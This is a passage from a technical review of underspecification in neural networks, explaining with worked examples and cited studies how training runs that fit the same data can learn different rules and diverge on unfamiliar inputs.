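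This also happens in nonlinear models. In a standard epidemic model, infections at first grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the average time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and *D* separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days gives the same early growth as a rate of 1.2 per day with one infectious day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of *D*.

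### From a small change in output to a large change in accuracy

Moving the output at (1, −1) by 0.1 changed accuracy there by 100 points. A classifier's answer depends on whether its output is above or below a threshold, which is zero here, so a small change in output can change the answer only if the output was already close to zero. Training pushes the output away from zero on ordinary examples, so a change of 0.1 at (1, 1) would not have changed any answer. Nothing pushes the output away from zero on examples where the cues conflict, such as (1, −1), so the same change can reverse the answer there.

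The change in accuracy also depends on how similar the distant examples are to one another. Suppose other details of each object add random variation to the output. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the change in the table lowers accuracy on conflicting examples from 85% to 17%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy falls only from 54% to 46%. The average output changes by 0.1 in both cases, but in the first case most of the examples are close enough to the threshold to cross it together. Correlated errors of this kind produced the wide spread on HANS.

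### How far a training example reaches

In a linear model, the effect of an undetermined weight keeps growing as the input moves further in that direction. Other models behave differently. A Gaussian-kernel predictor gives each training example an influence that fades with distance. With a single training example of value 1, the prediction at distance *d* is

*f*(*d*) = exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how far the influence reaches. The prediction at the training example itself is 1 for every ℓ, so the training data say nothing about which ℓ is right. Raising ℓ from 1.0 to 1.1, a 10% change, has these effects:

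| Distance | Prediction at ℓ = 1.0 | Prediction at ℓ = 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.191 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The setting's effect on the prediction grows with distance from the example, peaks at about one and a half length scales, and then shrinks. Close to the example, the data determine the prediction, and very far away the prediction is zero whatever the setting. Whether a change in the prediction also changes the answer depends on the threshold. The change at distance 3 is small, but it would alter the answer if the threshold were 0.02.

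Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured how far the influence of an example reaches in deep networks. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the loss on two examples, a small gradient step of size ε on the first changes the loss on the second by about −ε *g*₁·*g*₂. They call the pair stiff when *g*₁·*g*₂ is positive, meaning that learning from one example helps with the other. Among images of the same class, average stiffness declined as the images became less alike. Fort and colleagues fitted a line to this decline and recorded the distance at which the line reached zero.

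That distance shrank as training went on. It was also shorter in networks trained with higher learning rates, even when Fort and colleagues compared networks at the same training loss. The learning rate thus seems to affect a network's reach somewhat as ℓ affects the Gaussian predictor's, in a way that can't be detected from the training loss. This evidence is indirect because the images all came from ordinary collections such as CIFAR-10, and the experiment followed the effect of one tiny step rather than a whole training run.

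### The trace of the random start in deep networks

The theory of very wide networks combines a kernel with the memory of the starting weights. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is the product of two gradients of the network's output, Θ(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*)·∇*f*(*x*′), and so is closely related to stiffness. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on a known result for networks of unlimited width, trained to convergence on squared loss with a small learning rate. If *f*₀ is the untrained network, *X* the training inputs and *y* their labels, the trained network is

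*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + Θ(*x*, *X*) Θ(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ [*y* − *f*₀(*X*)].

The second term is a correction, which the training data determine once *f*₀ is given. At a training input, it replaces the untrained output with the label. Where the kernel links *x* only weakly to the training inputs, the correction is small and the output stays close to *f*₀(*x*), which depends on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues worked out the consequences for distant error in a simpler network with one hidden layer. The weights *W* of that layer are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights θ:

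*f*(*x*) = θᵀσ(*Wx*),

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. There are more output weights than training examples, and training picks the smallest θ that fits the data exactly. As the network, the data set and the number of inputs grow together, networks with different random *W* come to have the same error on ordinary test data. But their predictions remain about as different as that shared error allows.

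For any particular *W*, D'Amour and colleagues could find a small fixed shift that roughly tripled the network's squared error when added to every test input. The same shift hardly affected a network with a different random *W*. Each network is vulnerable to shifts in different directions, and ordinary test data do not reveal those directions. The shift is short compared with the inputs, so direction again matters more than distance. This is also a worst case, because they chose the shift with full knowledge of *W*, while the shift caused by a new camera or hospital would not be chosen to exploit a particular network's weakness.

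Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, looked for undetermined directions in a real network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The network had only 4,810 weights, so they could calculate how small changes to the starting weights would alter the final ones. Its training loss fell almost to zero. In about 3,000 independent directions, nearly two thirds of the total, training barely altered a change to the starting weights. It magnified changes in around 500 directions and shrank them in around 750.

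They then changed the trained weights along each direction and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. On ordinary test digits, the 3,000 directions had practically no effect. On images of random noise, they had about as much effect as the other directions, and on digits with inverted colours they were no longer dramatically weaker than the others. This can happen, for example, when a pixel is blank in every training image. The weights attached to that pixel get no gradient, so they keep their starting values, and they affect the predictions only when the pixel lights up, as it does when the colours are inverted.

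When Belrose and Scherlis trained the network on random noise instead of digits, most of the undetermined directions disappeared, because noise varies in every direction. The directions depended only weakly on the seed and the labels, which again suggests that the training images determine which directions are left open. These results are the closest match to the null-space argument in a trained network, but the network is tiny, and noise and inverted digits are extreme tests. Belrose and Scherlis also measured changes in probabilities rather than accuracy, and changed weights rather than settings.

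*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same contrast. A small weight change d*w* shifts the predicted probabilities for an input *x* by approximately ½ d*w*ᵀ*F*(*x*) d*w*, where the Fisher information matrix *F*(*x*) is computed from the gradients of the network's outputs. The method compares this shift with the effect of the weight change on the training set as a whole. An input whose prediction depends on weight changes that the training set does not constrain is probably unlike the training data.

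*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on the other half of the argument, which concerns thresholds. Novak and colleagues moved an input along a closed path through three training images of different digits and measured how steeply the network's predicted probabilities changed. The probabilities were much steadier near the three images than between them. On paths through random points, far from any digit, the steepness was the same all the way round. Predicted probabilities change steeply only where the network is undecided between classes, so the results suggest that inputs away from the data lie closer to a threshold. A small difference between two training runs would then change more answers there. Novak and colleagues did not test that last step, because they varied the inputs and not the settings, and they used only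 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits.

### Very distant inputs

The linear model and the Gaussian kernel make different predictions very far from the data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks behaved more like the kernel. Across eight data sets of images and text, with five training runs each, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data. The constant was usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels.

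Kang and colleagues traced this to the later layers, whose weights respond mainly to a few directions that the features of training inputs occupy. The features of distant inputs lie partly outside those directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. In the end, the network's biases, constants it adds regardless of the input, make up most of the output. The trend appeared with and without normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal signals.

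A network's output on distant examples can be nearly constant while its answer still depends on the seed. In the two-cue model, both outputs for (1, −1) were close to zero, the best constant when labels of +1 and −1 are equally common, yet accuracy went from 100% to 0%. As the signal weakens, the scores of different classes move closer together, so smaller differences between runs can change the answer. Kang and colleagues saw predictions approach the constant on data sets that included sketches of ImageNet classes. Sketches also gave Jordan the widest spread between seeds of his five ImageNet test sets. The spread should shrink again only when almost no signal is left, because a network that gives the same answer to every picture scores at chance when the classes are equally common, whichever answer it gives.

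The loss function determines the constant. Kang and colleagues trained some CIFAR-10 networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best prediction that ignores the picture is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and these networks abstained more often as the pictures became noisier. Ordinary classifiers earned a similar average reward on familiar pictures but almost never abstained on distant ones.

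The trend has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network, its predictions moved away from the constant. In networks that estimated age from photographs of faces, blurring the photographs moved the estimates toward the constant, but speckled noise raised them, perhaps because the networks treated uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the trend will hold.

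Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on three simple curves, with five random seeds for each. Beyond the range of the training data, standard networks continued in a straight line, and their outputs grew without limit. Adding a single normalization layer made the outputs level off. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues explain the straight lines in *Exactness at Inference* (2026). The networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their output is made up of straight pieces. The training data determine where the output bends, and past the last bend the outermost piece continues forever. If two networks agree at the edge of the data but continue from there in straight lines whose slopes differ by 0.1, their outputs will differ by 1 ten units further out.

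The two sets of experiments use different kinds of distance. Ziomek and colleagues made the inputs progressively larger, while Kang and colleagues mostly tested images with unfamiliar content but the usual range of brightness. Growing outputs matter most when the network has to predict a quantity. In a ReLU classifier without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies every class score by ten, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

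Ziomek and colleagues also proved that the levelling-off does not follow from the training data alone. When very wide networks with a normalization layer are trained by gradient descent from a random start, their average prediction over seeds stays within a fixed bound, however distant the input. But other networks with such layers can fit the training data as well as possible and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The bound therefore depends on which of the networks that fit the data gradient descent reaches. It applies to the average over seeds, so individual runs may still differ.

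### Where the linear account breaks down

Under the linear account, a small change to the starting weights changes the final weights in proportion to its size. Belrose and Scherlis tested this and found that, in one of their undetermined directions, the effect stayed proportional across seven orders of magnitude. In the direction that training magnified most, proportionality broke down before the change reached a size of 1, and the effect spread into other directions. A new seed changes the starting weights in all directions at once, so the linear calculation cannot fully capture its effect, even in this small network. In the larger networks that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, changing one weight early in training was enough to lead to a different basin.

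The wide-network formula assumes that the kernel Θ stays fixed during training, but in networks of ordinary width it changes. Fort and colleagues found that the distance over which each example affected others shrank as training went on. A fixed kernel can describe how a network combines the features it started with, but not how it learns new ones. The formula is therefore most reliable for small changes late in training or for fine-tuning that barely alters the features. It is less reliable for cases like the BERT runs on HANS, where networks may have learned different rules for the same sentences.

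## When two rules fit the training data equally well

The BERT runs that failed on swapped sentences may have learned a different rule from the runs that did better, not just a weaker version of the same rule. This is hard to check in natural language because nobody can list every rule that fits the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, instead trained 270 small networks on strings of brackets that two known rules label identically, then tested them on strings where the rules disagree.

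### Counting and nesting

Each network classifies a string of opening and closing brackets as true or false. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets up to and including that position. The counting rule outputs true if the depth is zero at the end of the string, which means the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the depth never fall below zero, so that no closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket.

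| String | Depth after each bracket | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training and ordinary test |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false | training and ordinary test |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | distant test only |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | distant test only |

The training set had 200,000 strings of 2 to 40 brackets, half satisfying both rules and half violating both. The distant test had 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were not properly nested. Li and colleagues scored it by the nesting rule, so a network that always applies that rule gets 100% and one that always applies the counting rule gets 0%. Because the training data fit both rules equally well, a score of 0% means that the network generalized differently, not that it learned its task badly.

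The networks were Transformers, the design behind BERT and most current language models. Each layer contains several attention heads, which set how much information one position takes from the others. Li and colleagues used one, two or three layers, two or four heads per layer, and a weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, with five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

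### What the networks learned

On the distant strings, the networks' answers formed three groups. One group counted, one came close to nesting, and a small third group answered true whenever the string began with an opening bracket. The number of layers mattered a great deal:

| Layers (90 networks each) | Scored exactly 0% (counting) | Scored at least 90% (close to nesting) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 |
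| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a network either follows a rule or doesn't, with little in between. This describes the one-layer networks well, but the deeper ones less well. Only three of the 270 networks applied the nesting rule to every distant string. About 53% settled at a distant accuracy below 20% or above 80% and stayed there for the rest of training. Another 7% were in the first-symbol group, which leaves about 40% with no stable rule by this measure.

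Chance had a large effect on the outcome. Li and colleagues compared runs that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of the data. In a plurality of cases, the accuracy of such runs on distant test examples differed by at least 10 points, and the largest difference was above 90 points. Starting weights and data order mattered about equally.

Weight decay made runs with the same settings more alike, pushing networks with one or three layers towards counting and networks with two layers towards nesting. At a weight decay of 0.01, all 30 two-layer networks leaned towards nesting. Weight decay is commonly said to favour the simplest rule that fits, and these results suggest that which rule is simplest depends on the network. Using four heads instead of two had no significant effect.

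A different architecture can remove most of the ambiguity about which rule a network learns. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier workshop version of the study, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule. LSTMs read a string one symbol at a time and keep a running memory, which may suit a rule that depends on the nesting depth at every step. The later version reports more cautiously that every LSTM scored above 60% on the distant strings, so none had learned the counting rule.

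Training length also mattered. Transformers that learned the nesting rule often did so long after their ordinary accuracy had levelled off, so stopping training at that point could produce a network with a different rule.

### A rule that appears only on distant strings

The first-symbol group, the strangest of the three, consists of 18 of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay. On ordinary strings, the first-symbol rule is right about every true string, since all of these begin with an opening bracket, but about only half of the false ones. That would give about 75% accuracy, but these networks had at least 99%, so they must have used something else on ordinary strings and relied on the first symbol when the strings were unfamiliar.

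Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. In support, they found that many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier, for a time, matched the first-symbol rule's accuracy on distant examples. With weight decay, all the one-layer networks ended up counting.

A simple score shows that a network could behave like this without switching between rules at all. Let *s* be +1 if the string starts with an opening bracket and −1 if it starts with a closing one, and let the network answer true when

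*s* − |*o*(*n*) − *c*(*n*)| > 0.

All the strings have even length, so unequal totals differ by at least 2, which makes the score −1 or lower and the answer false. When the string is properly nested, the score is +1 and the answer is true. Every training string therefore gets the right label. On a distant string the totals always match, so the second term is zero and the first symbol alone decides the answer. Replacing *s* with a constant 1 changes no answer on the training strings, but it turns the score into the counting rule.

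The first-symbol networks scored about 55% on the distant test because of how Li and colleagues built the test. Among strings with *k* opening and *k* closing brackets, half begin with a closing bracket, and a fraction 1/(*k* + 1) are properly nested. Removing the nested strings, which all begin with an opening bracket, raises the share that begin with a closing one to (*k* + 1)/(2*k*). For a string of 20 brackets, close to the average length, that is 55%. A network that follows a simple rule without exception can therefore get a middling score on a distant test, and someone who saw only the score might think the network was guessing.

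### Predicting the rule from attention

We can't tell which rule a network follows from its answers on ordinary strings, because nearly all those answers are right. Li and colleagues looked at the attention heads instead. Each network gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, and every head distributes a fixed total of attention from that marker over the string. The researchers called a position a violation if the depth there is below zero. In `())(((`, for example, only the third position is a violation. Both rules label this string false, so it can appear in training. The counting rule doesn't use the position of a violation, but under the nesting rule a single violation makes the string false.

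A head counted as hierarchical if a threshold on its attention separated the violations from the other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the distant strings. However, about a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out networks. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing nesting networks from the rest; random guessing would score 0.5.

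| Basis of the prediction | Other networks had the same settings | No other network had the same depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks have already been tested, a network's settings predict its rule better than its attention does. Attention becomes useful for untried settings, which predict almost nothing on their own. Even then, its AUC is about 0.75, so many of its predictions are wrong.

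A pattern in a network can predict which rule it follows without helping it carry out that rule. To check this, Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal weights and tested the networks again. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average. On distant strings, the effect depended on where the hierarchical heads attended. If a head gave most attention to violations, equalizing the weights made the network nest less. But in most networks with hierarchical heads, the head did this only when the last position was itself a violation. The last position of a distant string never is, so these heads gave most attention to the other positions. Equalizing the weights made these networks nest more, so the heads had been interfering with nesting even though their presence predicted it.

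This reversal appeared only when Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on distant strings. About a quarter of the heads that matched the last position on ordinary strings switched to violations on distant ones. When they sorted the heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, removing either kind tended to reduce nesting. A researcher with only ordinary strings could therefore predict the rule fairly well but would reach a different conclusion about what the heads do. The change in a network's ordinary accuracy after the removal was also only weakly correlated with the change in its distant accuracy (a correlation of 0.24).

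### The same choice in English grammar

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 language models that turn statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model can produce this question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, since they are the same word here. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

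All 79 models had the same settings and perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences, and differed essentially only in their seed. They again split into a group that used the main auxiliary and a group that used the first one. An attention head that picked out the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences predicted which rule a model used, with an AUC of 0.76. Removing these heads changed accuracy on sentences that distinguish the two rules by less than one point, so the models did not depend on them to apply the rule.

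The training procedure came from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), a study of how the data affect which rule a model learns. Training text with many clauses embedded in the middle of sentences led models to the grammatical rule, and simpler text led them to the first-auxiliary rule. Results were least stable with mixtures of the two, where runs with different seeds ended up with different rules and a single run could swing between them during training.

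### Why runs fall into groups

The two-cue model of the previous section does not explain why runs should form groups. With small starting weights, it would end almost every run with the two cues sharing the work about equally. Networks with several layers multiply weights together, and a small change to the model shows what difference this makes. Let the output be

*f*(*x*) = *u*₁²*x*₁ + *u*₂²*x*₂,

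as if each cue passed through the same weight twice. Training on the input (1, 1) with label 1 multiplies both weights by the same factor at every step, 1 + 2η(1 − *u*₁² − *u*₂²). The ratio between them therefore never changes, and training ends when *u*₁² + *u*₂² = 1. If one weight starts at 0.01 and the other at 0.02, the second cue ends up with 80% of the total. When both starting weights are random draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, 41% of runs give one of the cues more than 90% of the total, and only 13% end with a split between 40:60 and 60:40. The larger weight grows faster, so a small early difference becomes a large final one.

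Small changes to the training settings have a larger effect for the same reason. If both weights start at 0.01 and training takes small steps, raising the second cue's learning rate from 0.9 to 1.1 times the first's moves the output on the conflicting input (1, −1) from about 0.42 to −0.38. In the linear model, the same change moved it from 0.05 to −0.05.

The squared weights also produce basins that are separate along a straight line. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the training example perfectly, but halfway between them, at (½, ½), the output is only ½ and the loss rises from 0 to ⅛. The loss stays at zero on a curved path around the circle *u*₁² + *u*₂² = 1. Curved paths often connect good solutions in real networks too, so researchers usually test for separate basins along straight lines.

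Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such barriers between the 100 BERT runs that McCoy and colleagues had trained. For two runs with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the loss L at points on the line between them. The height of the barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

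One comparison used the five runs that did best on the word-overlap sentences in HANS and the five that did worst. Along a straight line between the weights of two runs in the same group, the loss rose little or not at all. Between runs from different groups, the line often crossed a high barrier, where the loss rose and then fell again. The loss was measured on ordinary MNLI examples, so the barrier was visible without any distant data.

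Juneja and colleagues then sorted the runs into two clusters according to the barriers between them. A run's cluster was a much better predictor of its accuracy on the word-overlap sentences than its sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises around the final weights. Runs in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Runs in the larger cluster were more sensitive to grammar, but this made them more likely to predict that a sentence entails every complete clause inside it. Each cluster did better than the other on one type of distant sentence and worse on another.

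The clusters also differed significantly in accuracy on an ordinary test, so the split was partly visible there. They were not sharply separated, and runs near the edge of the better cluster behaved a little more like runs in the other one.

Longer training did not move all the runs into one cluster. Juneja and colleagues followed BERT runs on a different task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Some runs near the boundary between the clusters drifted into the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved further in.

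When Kwok and colleagues trained image networks from scratch, disturbing one weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier between two copies of a network. Halfway through training, the disturbance had to be about 10% of the size of the starting weights. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the copies were probably not the same network with its parts in a different order. On two of the language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pre-training had the largest barriers, so more pre-training did not always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues measured loss and internal features but not accuracy on distant test examples, so we can't tell from their experiments how often a network in a new basin has also learned a new rule.

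### Success and failure on longer sequences

Networks that differ only in their random seed can also split into groups when the distant examples are longer than the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to count from one number to another. The training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. They trained 250 copies of each network size, each with a different seed. At many sizes, some copies did very well on the long sequences, others failed almost completely, and few fell in between. They found the same split on an addition task with 200 seeds per size, where they trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

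When the scores have two peaks, few runs score near the average. If 40% of runs score 95% and the rest score 5%, the average is 41%. Changing a setting can move the average by affecting how often runs succeed or how well the successful runs do. Zhao and colleagues found that, over part of the range of widths, making the counting networks wider reduced the share of runs that succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

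The scoring could have exaggerated the gap, because a sequence counted as correct only if every number in it was right. If a sequence has 60 steps and errors are independent, about 55% of sequences are fully correct when each step is right 99% of the time, but fewer than 5% are when each step is right 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore also recorded the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct step. The runs often still formed two groups on this measure, so the strict scoring was not the only cause.

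They looked for the same pattern in the Qwen2.5 language models, using the multiple-choice test MMLU. They replaced each model's last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 20 random seeds. When 5% of the mixture was multiple-choice questions, most runs of the smallest model, with half a billion weights, scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, and above 20%, they all beat the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. For a model with three times as many weights, none of the runs failed at 10%.

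The failing copies had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split concerns a basic skill rather than a choice between two ways of reasoning. The test was also an ordinary one rather than a distant one, because the training mixture included MMLU-style questions. The split still shows that copies of a model with hundreds of millions of weights can fall into two groups.

### When some examples contradict the shortcut

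In the bracket task, no training example separates the two rules. Real training data more often contain a few examples on which the shortcut fails. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) varied the number of these examples. They trained small Transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. Chou and Hoang trained 30 runs for each combination of settings and recorded how many reached 100% accuracy on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

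| Training examples on which the shortcut works | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% of runs |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Reducing the contradicting examples from half of the data to a tenth helped the larger network but hurt the smaller one. The larger network's improvement is surprising because balancing the data is a common remedy for shortcuts.

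Chou and Hoang's explanation is that a network gets almost no gradient from examples it already answers correctly and confidently, so once it has learned the shortcut, most of the training signal comes from examples that contradict the shortcut. A two-layer network may have enough capacity to learn the sum as well, while a one-layer network stays stuck on the shortcut. The gradient from contradicting examples ended up about 17 times as large as the gradient from the others in the two-layer networks at 90%, and about 9 times as large in the stuck one-layer networks.

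If each gradient is an average over its own group, then when the network stops changing, 0.9 times one average must cancel 0.1 times the other, which gives a ratio of exactly 9. A ratio of 9 therefore doesn't show that the contradicting examples had more influence on the network than the rest. Only the excess above 9 in the two-layer networks needs a further explanation, and it could as easily be a result of learning the true rule as a cause. Chou and Hoang say that their measurements are correlations and that they have not tested the cause directly.

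They repeated the experiment with three more pairs of rule and shortcut. Two-layer networks always did worst, or tied for worst, when the shortcut was no better than chance. The benefit of a second layer was less consistent. In one version, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by three, the best one-layer setting succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer setting in 27%.

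The success rates also include runs that later lost the rule. With four times the weight decay, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs reached 100% at some point, but 15 of them fell back to near-shortcut performance.

### Language models that change rules during training

A model can also switch between rules during a single training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested two families of open language models, OLMo3 and Apertus, using copies saved at different points in pre-training. In one test, they gave the model a few sums whose correct answers were 1, 2 and 3, then asked for 68 − 60. The model answers 8 if it does the arithmetic and 4 if it continues the series.

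The OLMo3 model with 32 billion weights scored 81% on this test after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read. After about 1% more training, at 2.19 trillion tokens, it scored 0%. After another 1%, at 2.21 trillion, it scored 81.7%. Its accuracy on ten standard tests changed smoothly throughout. Wen and colleagues saw similar jumps on tests where a model had to ignore a familiar label, a common misconception or an intuitive wrong answer.

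Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the jumps. The jumps also appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to each answer, so they did not come only from a small shift across a threshold. One further training step barely changed the results, even with a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five successive copies reduced the jumps but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for limited space in the network, and that recent training data determine which prevails.

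Unlike in the bracket task, the ambiguity here is in the prompt. Its examples fit two rules, and the model has to apply one of them each time it answers. The model may be able to apply both throughout training, with training changing only which one it uses. The jumps in accuracy were also specific to each test. Accuracies on two collections of reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43 over the course of training, and the correlation between reviews and topic labels was below 0.1. A saved copy of the model that does well on one of these tests is therefore not generally better at resisting shallow patterns.

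### From artificial tasks to natural data

The bracket networks had between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and two rules fit their training data exactly. Li and colleagues expect chance and single attention heads to matter less in larger models, but still to matter. They also point out that their method requires knowing the possible rules in advance. A researcher who did not know about nesting would have no reason to look for heads that track violations.

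Agents that learn from rewards face the same kind of choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze game where the goal could be recognised by its colour or its shape. They then had the agents choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. Earlier work had suggested that such agents prefer colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced this preference to agents that detected the goal through one particular colour channel of the image, and found that it could change when they repeated the training with a new seed. Because the game uses simple pictures, the study is better evidence that the result extends to reinforcement learning than that it extends to natural data.

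The BERT runs provide the best evidence from natural data, although they cluster less distinctly than the bracket networks and their ordinary accuracies differ slightly. One would expect both if natural data contain a few examples that favour one rule over the other.

Image classifiers provide much less evidence that different training runs learn different rules. Juneja and colleagues note that earlier studies of fine-tuned image networks usually found all the runs in one basin, and that networks trained from scratch often shared a basin once their neurons were reordered to match. They suggest that recognising an image may depend mostly on combining local textures and curves, while grammar requires one consistent analysis of the whole sentence. The spreads in accuracy that Jordan measured on sketches and unusual photographs were also far too small to suggest that some runs had learned one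 rule and some another. Many small differences in features could produce them.

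## Accuracy on classes absent from training

An image classifier's features matter more when the classes are new, because a linear probe can use only those features. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different settings and found that the results of probes on other classes varied widely between networks. They attribute this to compression, since a network that learns to recognise only ten classes may lose distinctions needed to tell other classes apart.

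### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Chou and colleagues trained 48 networks for each architecture and optimizer, covering every combination of four learning rates, four weight decay values and three seeds. They used both SGD and AdamW for five architectures, and only SGD for four more sizes of ResNet and VGG. They trained for 200 epochs, and every network they analysed classified more than 99% of the training images correctly. They probed all of these networks on CIFAR-100, and also probed two of the SGD sets on a selection of ImageNet classes.

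Probe accuracy varied widely. On their conference poster, Chou and colleagues plot the CIFAR-100 probe accuracy of the AdamW networks on an axis from about 40% to 80%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the five architectures rather than from the settings.

The networks' in-distribution (ID) test accuracies ranged from 88% to 95%, though the paper describes them as nearly identical. The weakest networks made more than twice as many errors as the best. Test accuracy varied far less among Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, which differed only in seed. Comparing networks within one architecture is fairer. The table gives the correlation between ID test accuracy and probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 for each set of networks.

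| Architecture | SGD | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| VGG-19 | −0.96 | 0.41 |
| MobileNet | −0.89 | 0.12 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | −0.53 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet-121 | −0.24 | 0.45 |

In-distribution (ID) accuracy was a very strong predictor of accuracy on new classes for some architectures, although Chou and colleagues call it a weak and inconsistent one. Among the VGG-19 networks trained with SGD, higher ID accuracy almost always went with lower accuracy on new classes. The sign of the correlation changes with the optimizer, and a developer would need distant test data to find out which sign applies.

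Unlike the BERT runs, these VGG-19 networks had real differences in accuracy on the ordinary test, since noise in those scores could not have correlated so strongly with probe accuracy. The settings that raised ordinary accuracy lowered accuracy on new classes.

It is unclear how small a change in settings would be enough to move probe accuracy. Even neighbouring learning rates in the grids differ by a factor of at least 2, and Chou and colleagues report correlations across whole grids, not the change in probe accuracy from one setting to the next. They also pool the three seeds, so the correlations don't show how much of the spread comes from the seed alone. Their significance tests treat the 48 networks as independent although every three share the same settings, which probably makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

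### How a network can lose a distinction

A network that separates dogs from trucks doesn't need to separate one breed of dog from another. Suppose that *y* is +1 or −1 according to the training class, and that *z* is +1 or −1 according to some other property that varies within both classes. Let the network's features be

(*y*, *sz*),

plus random variation in each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, from other details of the picture. The number *s* sets how much of the second property survives in the features.

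| *s* | Accuracy on the training classes | Probe accuracy on the other property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 58% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |

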